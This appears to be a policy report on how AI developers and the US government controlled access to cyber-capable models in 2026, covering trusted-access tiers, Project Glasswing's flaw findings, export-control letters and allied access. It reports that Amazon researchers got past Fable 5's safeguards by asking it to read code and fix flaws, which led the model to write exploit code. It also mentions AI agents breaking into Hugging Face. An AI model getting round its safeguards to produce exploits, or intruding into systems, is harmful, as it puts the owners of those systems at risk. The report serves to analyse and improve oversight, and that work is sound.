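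By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates them with a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When a user asks for a program that exploits the flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers to write a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. For a user with trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but declines a request to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, writes a program to attack the live target and successfully tests it on the local test server.

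OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. The highest level of access therefore depends heavily on the user having permission to attack the target, which a passport check cannot establish. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have authorisation. A developer could require users to register the systems they own or have contracts to test, and block live attacks on anything else.

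OpenAI presented its design as the fairer one. Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. In practice the two programmes overlapped. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up, mostly large banks and security firms, and five of them were also Glasswing launch partners. Basic access was much more open than access to the most permissive model.

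Anthropic later moved closer to OpenAI's approach. It added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, many of them abroad. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the three tiers, and Glasswing's members moved into the highest. Individuals who pass the checks can now use a Mythos model for defensive work, whereas in April only organisations Anthropic had chosen could do so.

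Matthew Ferren, a former US defence official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that unauthorised parties had reportedly gained access to restricted models. This was one of two developments said to have led to the US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's newest models. Ferren does not say who these parties were or how they got in, so readers cannot tell from his account which control failed.

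Giving more organisations access makes such a breach more likely. If each organisation independently has a 2% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does is 64% with 50 organisations and 98% with 200. The 2% is an illustration, but a programme of any size should expect stolen accounts and plan to detect them quickly.

### Matching access to the defender

Both programmes are forms of differential access. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, describes this as shaping who can use cyber-capable models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The 2025 scheme offers developers three approaches, from least to most restrictive.

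- **Promote access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available, perhaps by publishing the weights, and encourages important defenders to adopt them through early access or subsidies.
- **Manage access** suits capabilities of medium risk. The developer checks users' identities, controls which functions each can use, and gives priority to defenders whose work protects many others.
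- **Deny by default** suits the most dangerous capabilities. Only a few defenders get them, under close monitoring. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments do.

To decide who gets access, the developer first assesses what the model can do, including abilities others might add with better tools or further training. It then sets a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software. Finally, it assesses how well each group of defenders could use the model and keep it secure, and how much other people depend on that group.

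A large cloud company has skilled security staff and many people depend on it, so it can work with the model directly. A water utility may serve millions of people but have hardly any security staff, so giving it an account would achieve little, and a service run by someone else would help more. An independent researcher may be highly skilled even though few people depend on them directly, and could use a vetted account with limits. Under the scheme, a government or developer could use the most dangerous models itself to test other organisations' defences, so that those organisations learn their weaknesses without using the model.

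The main advantage of this scheme over an ordinary risk assessment is that it takes into account whether a defender can benefit from access. Its weakness is that someone has to decide who counts as important. It also tends to favour organisations that already have good security, unless the developer makes a separate effort for those that don't.

In August, Anthropic began offering the results of its restricted model to organisations that could not use the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. Customers of these products cannot ask the model to write an exploit. In Anthropic's own scanning product, a person has to approve every patch before anyone can apply it.

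This arrangement is probably the most promising for small organisations, because it requires less expertise from them and limits what a misuser can do. A list of unpatched flaws is still valuable to an attacker, so the provider has to verify that customers own the code they submit.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Participants in access programmes have found flaws much faster than people have repaired them. By 22 May 2026, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some partners did fix flaws quickly. Mozilla found and repaired 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

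Progress was slower in open-source software, where Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

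Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But the company acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the number of findings had grown to more than 29,000, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, used Anthropic's public records to track what happened next.

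| Anthropic's open-source records | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In eight weeks, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. The 217 fixes amount to 0.6% of all findings, but most findings had not reached anyone who could fix them. It is fairer to count only the flaws reported to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,080 distinct flaws that Anthropic had reported to them from the public list (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

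Even that percentage is probably too low. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the company's records. The records also omit partners' private repairs, and Mozilla's 271 repairs in one Firefox version exceed the records' total. The records are therefore evidence about volunteer-maintained software, not Glasswing as a whole. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported in October that the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws, but that count does not measure how many systems became safer.

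VulnCheck also argues that the danger looks exaggerated, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. This evidence is weaker than it seems. The number could be low because the flaws were unimportant, or because the programme worked and defenders repaired them before attackers learned of them.

The rise in duplicates is more worrying. VulnCheck had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw first. If other researchers can find it, attackers probably can too.

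Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen did not describe security flaws, six described minor ones, and nine still needed a decision. His experience shows that skipping the human check moves that work to maintainers, though one project's results do not disprove Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real.

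Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Companies used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software within three weeks, many more than volunteers had patched using reports from the restricted model. The flaws differed in severity, but the comparison suggests that staff, money and authority to change the code often matter more than access to the best model.

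When choosing which defenders get access, a developer should ask how quickly each can test and install a fix, because extra months of exclusive access add little if defenders are slow to install fixes. It should also pay for fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and started a programme that sends engineers to organisations defending power grids, water systems and transport networks. Its $35 million fund for open-source security, paid in usage credits, also covers patching.

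Some defenders, such as hospitals and utilities, cannot install every patch because their systems must run all day. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that patching everything would disrupt these operators and is often unnecessary. They propose AI systems that use information about current threats to recommend other protections when an operator cannot patch.

### What Gold Eagle adds

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 to coordinate this work. The clearinghouse collects reports of software flaws from government and industry, ranks them by urgency and helps organise repairs. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the country's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

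Unlike a single AI company, a clearinghouse can tell two companies that they are scanning the same software, or notice that several minor reports affect one essential system. Inside Privacy notes that avoiding duplicate scans is one of the clearinghouse's official aims. This could save maintainers time if companies share their findings early enough.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the programme cannot make anyone fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it mainly as a way to coordinate. At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The omission about data protection is serious because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an excellent target for a hostile state. Experts interviewed for Geller's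 *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Who chooses the defenders

When access to a model gives a security company an advantage, the developer's choice of users affects competition as well as safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The developers also hope to make money from these models, so they might favour their large customers without intending to. An outsider who sees only the final list of users could not tell whether this had happened.

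Published criteria are an improvement on private selection, but under Anthropic's rules, applicants who meet the criteria can still be rejected and may not know why. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be best placed to carry out such work. That body could set the criteria, hear appeals and publish rejection rates by country and size of organisation. It would need some power over developers, because if it could only advise them, they would still decide who gets access.

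Small defenders face other obstacles even when they are eligible. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Prices have since fallen by about two-thirds. Once a participant's credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. But a small hospital would still need someone who knew how to use the model and act on the results.

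Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to fill these gaps by negotiating access to models, including cheaper ones, for federal agencies, their contractors and infrastructure operators. They also want agencies to examine software written for the government, which Glasswing does not cover and only they have the authority to fix. Ferren argues similarly for public funding, because companies with shareholders may not keep subsidising defenders.

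Ferren would go further and give these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious users get them too. This is easier to justify for tools that only find and repair flaws in a customer's own code than for a model that will prepare attacks on live websites.

### Restrictions that users cannot see

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos models for the general public. The model gave limited answers to users whom Anthropic suspected of trying to copy it, without telling them. The company apologised on 11 June, after this became known.

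A developer may hide a limit to slow down people who are distilling its model. If it openly blocks their account, they know they need a new one, but if it quietly gives them worse answers, they may waste weeks training on poor data. However, the developer will sometimes suspect the wrong person, and an honest user who doesn't know about the restriction can't challenge it. This can be dangerous in security work, because when a weakened model misses a flaw, its answer looks just as reassuring as when a strong model finds none.

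Fable 5's limits on security questions were easier to recognise. The model passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8, and critics complained that this happened with any question about cyber security. Anthropic said it was being deliberately conservative at launch and acknowledged that this would affect some legitimate work. Users who know that a weaker model has answered can look for help elsewhere or apply for trusted access.

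Developers should therefore tell users whenever they reduce a model's abilities, although they need not reveal what triggered the decision. A developer that suspects distillation can slow the account down, ask the user for verification or close the account. Ferren adds that allied countries will not adopt American models whose performance a developer can secretly reduce.

### Access during an emergency

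The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another weakness in these safeguards. The hosted models that refused to analyse the company's logs were reacting to the attack commands in them, which investigators have to examine. The responders in Commey's account could switch to GLM-5.2 because they had the skill and hardware to run a large open-weight model at short notice. Many victims of an attack would not be able to do this.

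Anthropic's Defense Access tier now explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. But its two-day target for decisions is too slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder, and normal data retention may be unacceptable if the logs contain customers' secrets.

Pre-approved emergency access would avoid the delay of checking an organisation during an attack. The organisation would pass the checks in advance and name the people allowed to respond to an incident. During an attack, one of them would activate the access, which would switch off automatically after perhaps 72 hours unless the developer extended it. The model could then read malicious code and reconstruct what the intruder did, but not attack other systems. The developer would log the session and review it afterwards. The developer and the organisation would need to rehearse, since an unexpected refusal is hard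 to fix during an attack.

The responders would also need somewhere safe to analyse the data. A developer could offer a private server that deletes the logs after the review, or run its monitoring inside the customer's own systems. Even then, an organisation should keep a tested open-weight model ready, because a victim that could investigate only with a hosted model might have to send its evidence to the company responsible for the attack. In Hugging Face's case, that company was OpenAI.

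## Restricting a model by export law

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter overriding Anthropic's decisions about who could use its most capable model and with which safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to control access to an AI model.

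### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of defenders in Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to a report carried by Gizmodo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials, including the Treasury secretary, about the research.

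At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply and could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

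Lutnick sent two more letters. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* noted that he could change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
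|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | First letter | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Second letter | Still off | Listed organisations may have it |
| 30 June | Third letter | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Public worldwide | Some US organisations, with more to follow |

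Some later accounts get the timing of these events wrong. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places the second letter one week after the first, but it came two weeks after. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, four days after the letter that allowed it.

The government remained involved in deciding who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would regain access.

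### What the letter relied on

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can issue one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally involves. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

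Accounts differ about the legal authority because lawyers at first had to guess it. Just Security, writing before the letter was public, pointed to Commerce's powers over activities that might help develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it cited two other provisions:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
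- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither provision fits the order well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But a rule about particular countries is a strange basis for cutting off a Canadian programmer or a British hospital. On the emerging-technology provision, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process the statute requires. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what evidence and criteria he had used.

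The order applied to foreign nationals in the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to them as an export to their home country. Rozenshtein warned that applying the rule to Anthropic's employees could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. After two weeks, the second letter exempted those employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5, the model whose safeguards needed fixing. The Fable 5 restriction lasted until 30 June.

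### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law was written for things that move from one person to another, but when someone uses a hosted model, only text moves. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the Commerce Department could treat as the export, and the choice determines whom a control affects.

| Treated as the export | Who needs permission | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
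| The weights | Foreign recipients of a copy, including employees who work with the weights | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so this would not stop them from using the model |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has traditionally not counted remote use of software as an export |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive controlled information | Commerce would need to show which answers are controlled, and why filters are not enough |

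Lutnick's letter took the broadest of these positions by controlling access to the model. BIS's own record contains a good deal of evidence against that position. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June.

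Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. A release has to reveal something about the technology itself. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the weights, the design or the source code.

In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the order argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

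Commerce's most promising reply is that a foreign company could use distillation, training its own model on millions of Fable 5's answers, so access could transfer part of the technology even though the weights never move. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. If sharing ordinary software isn't a controlled release just because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code, it is hard to see why distillation would make access to a chatbot one.

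The comparison is persuasive about the current regulations, but it does not show that Congress should leave distillation unregulated. Even so, distillation would justify a narrower control. Copying a model this way takes an enormous number of exchanges, so a rule to prevent it could limit the volume of use or require identity checks without blocking individual questions from foreign customers.

The theory that a model's dangerous answers are controlled exports avoids the question of whether anything was released, because the user clearly receives the answer. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than particular answers, and it did not identify the controlled items the models would help anyone make.

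Sanctions law would not have been an easy alternative. The Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia, but the statute protects the free flow of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued the government on 23 June. The company used Fable 5 to build and run its product and had employees in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded Commerce's authority and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide what counts as an export.

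### The rule that would have covered weights

The United States had previously tried a more conventional approach with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added the weights of certain closed models to the list of controlled items. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation".

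Many accounts say the rule was rescinded on that date or earlier, but BIS did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the parts BIS then deleted included the entry for model weights. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained a control designed for AI models, but the government had disowned it.

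The older rule had an important advantage over the letter because it was public and applied to every developer whose model met its criteria. A company could read the rule before deciding what to train or where to store the weights, whereas Anthropic learned about its restriction three days after launch.

However, the Diffusion Rule would not have dealt with the problem Commerce described in June. Controlling the weights makes it harder for a developer to send them to a data centre abroad or give them to a foreign partner, but it does not stop a user in another country from getting past a hosted model's safeguards. A government worried about jailbreaks needs power over how developers provide hosted access, which export law does not clearly give it.

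Mayer Brown suggests a middle course in which BIS would publish the technical features that make a model a concern, using its temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then at least know what the government was looking for.

### Whether the order was justified

Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction in his first letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's thinking. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks claimed that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Sacks's account, the order was a last resort. Kessler later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon, and referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, which tests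 models for the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described a much smaller problem. Anthropic called the technique narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. When the company then repeated Amazon's test on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

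Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached it too. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models posed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes his view that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order.

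These findings show that the order did not stop anyone from using the capability Amazon had demonstrated. A user who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could get the same help that evening from several substitutes, including a Chinese one that American licensing could not restrict.

The government could still argue that the demonstration showed only the minimum the jailbreak could do. Anthropic itself considered the model behind Fable 5's safeguards better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. An official who learned that someone had bypassed those safeguards could not immediately know what else the technique could do. That is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days while experts tested it, particularly if, as Sacks said, Anthropic had refused to act.

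The weakness in Fable 5's filters is a poor argument for restricting Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had few cyber safeguards to bypass. Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully, and the weakness gave no new reason to distrust them. By including Mythos 5 in the restrictions, Commerce took the stronger tool away from the people who were using it to repair software.

Security professionals made a similar complaint in an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions. More than 80 executives and experts had signed it when HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it, and the German Marshall Fund puts the number at over 100. The signatories argued that the order would slow down people trying to fix flaws before attackers found them. Some worked for companies with a commercial stake in AI, such as Nvidia, but the argument holds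 for any defender who had no equivalent tool.

Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks officials wanted to block everyone, Americans included, and used export law because it was available (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). Nobody has published evidence of that intention, though it would explain why Commerce gave Anthropic so little time to separate foreign users from American ones.

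Another criticism, made by the R Street Institute, is that export controls cannot work on software because they need physical chokepoints, such as inventories that inspectors can track by serial number. This holds for downloaded weights, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in its server. Although Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, it had no way to cut off only the people the order named.

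### What the government got in return

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic when he lifted the controls: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

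Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The technique had given attackers almost nothing new, but the new filter interrupts ordinary users' harmless programming work more often than the old one did. Tom's Hardware also points out that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing to stop techniques nobody has found yet.

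Anthropic's other commitments may be more useful. It promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. But it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to much of this without a shutdown.

The dispute also exposed the lack of any agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four questions:

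- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first question and low on the second. It might score higher on the other two, because asking a model to read and fix code takes little skill. A government could reasonably require a high score on the first question before withdrawing a model, since withdrawal would withhold nothing if the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools. The government should have someone other than the developer do the scoring.

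Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the final letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Emergency powers have to be fast, but safeguards against their misuse can come afterwards. An order could expire after two weeks unless officials published their reasons and an outside reviewer agreed. It could also exempt the developer's staff and vetted defenders from the first day, rather than two weeks later as Lutnick did for Mythos 5.

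### Voluntary vetting

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order intended to make such confrontations unnecessary. It invited developers to give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release and to work with officials on choosing trusted partners for early access. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

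Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A 30-day review is long enough to test a model and burdens developers less, but it is usually too short for defenders to prepare. Suppose selected defenders had the model for the whole period, needed 4.8 months on average to deploy protection, and faced adversaries who needed four to seven months to find a substitute. Under the formula for defender-first windows, their chance of deploying protection before both the release and the first substitute would be about 17% with 30 days and 34% to 38% with 90.

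OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the first prominent test of the new approach. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. It did so at the government's request, although it said Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI called this a temporary step and said such a process should not "become the long-term default".

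Commerce did not need to send OpenAI a licensing letter. The following month, a member of Congress asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order. Developers can legally refuse a voluntary review, but they have seen that BIS may then restrict their models.

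In July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter said the companies now needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners. The White House disputed this and said participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a general policy, but their account matches events in June, when officials approved the recipients of both Mythos 5 and Sol.

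The administration settled the details of its framework with leading AI companies in early August but declined to publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main points from reports and people who knew about the talks. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though a source said it did not clearly define either condition. Developers submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. Officials from several agencies review it in a secure environment that logs all access, and the company's employees may have limited use of it during the review.

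That last restriction could close a gap in access controls. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were partly running on an unreleased model, so a rule that begins at public release would not have covered them. But a review of a nearly finished model comes too late to prevent harm during months of training and internal testing.

Secrecy makes the framework hard to judge and may give large companies an advantage. Smaller developers do not know whether their models qualify, and those that publish weights fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy group, joined a coalition that asked Trump on 9 September to release the document. Some of its contents, such as the tests for hacking ability, may need to stay secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them, but there is no such need to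 hide the definition of a covered model, the time limits or the procedure for disagreements.

By mid-October the administration still had not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a restriction that would affect any joint testing with allies.

### The September accord

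On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team verifies that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

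These layers do not determine who may use a model, but they could make access decisions more reliable, because an auditor might discover that a filter does not work or that a company has ignored a warning. However, the auditor's findings go to the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps another letter from the Commerce Department.

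### What applies in December 2026

| Measure | Current position | Effect on access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce withdrew it on 30 June but may reimpose it | None at present |
| AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights | BIS removed it on 19 November | None |
| June executive order and August framework | Voluntary | Officials may review advanced closed models for up to 30 days before release |
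| September accord | Voluntary | No direct effect |
| November rule on remote access | Binding | Restricts access to chips, not to models |

The November rule covers advanced chips and servers. It is easy to misread because of the title of its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

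BIS thus found a way to limit remote access without claiming that access is an export. The licence covers the chips, which are physically exported, and depends on how the data centre will use them. No similar method is available for a model that stays on its developer's American servers. If BIS wants to restrict one again, it will have to return to the disputed theory in Lutnick's letter or get a new power from Congress. Developers have no published test for whether their next model might prompt such a letter.

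## Sharing tests and access with allied countries

When one country restricts a model, its allies still use the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment as everyone else. An attacker who gets the capability from another source can use it against a Belgian hospital as easily as an American one. But the Belgian hospital cannot scan its systems with the restricted model, and its government cannot test the model to find out what attackers will soon be able to do. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the most capable models come mainly from outside the EU, and that foreign companies and governments decide who may use them, often without explaining how they decide.

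Allies without access to a restricted model still benefit when Apple or Microsoft uses it to repair its own products, because customers everywhere receive the update. But nobody in the United States is likely to repair an ally's national tax system or the records software of a regional health service. For those systems, the ally needs its own access or someone with access to do the work.

The formula for defender-first windows gives a rough estimate of how much a late start hurts allied defenders. Suppose defenders need 4.8 months on average to deploy protection once they have a model, as in Commey's illustration. If allied defenders get the model D years after American ones, their chance of finishing before adversaries find a substitute is multiplied by e^(−sD), where s is the yearly rate at which adversaries find substitutes.

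| Delay for allied defenders | Adversary needs 4 months on average | Adversary needs 7 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 59% |
| Two weeks | 41% | 56% |
| Eight weeks | 29% | 46% |
| Six months | 10% | 25% |

A short delay uses up little of the time allies have, while a delay of several months uses up most of it. This result depends little on the assumption of a constant rate. If the adversary always needed exactly four months, an eight-week delay would lower the allies' chance from 57% to 36%.

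### How the EU got into Project Glasswing

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, no EU agency received Mythos Preview. Only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate the model at first, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic told the Commission over the last weekend of May, about eight weeks after the launch, that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the decision on 1 June.

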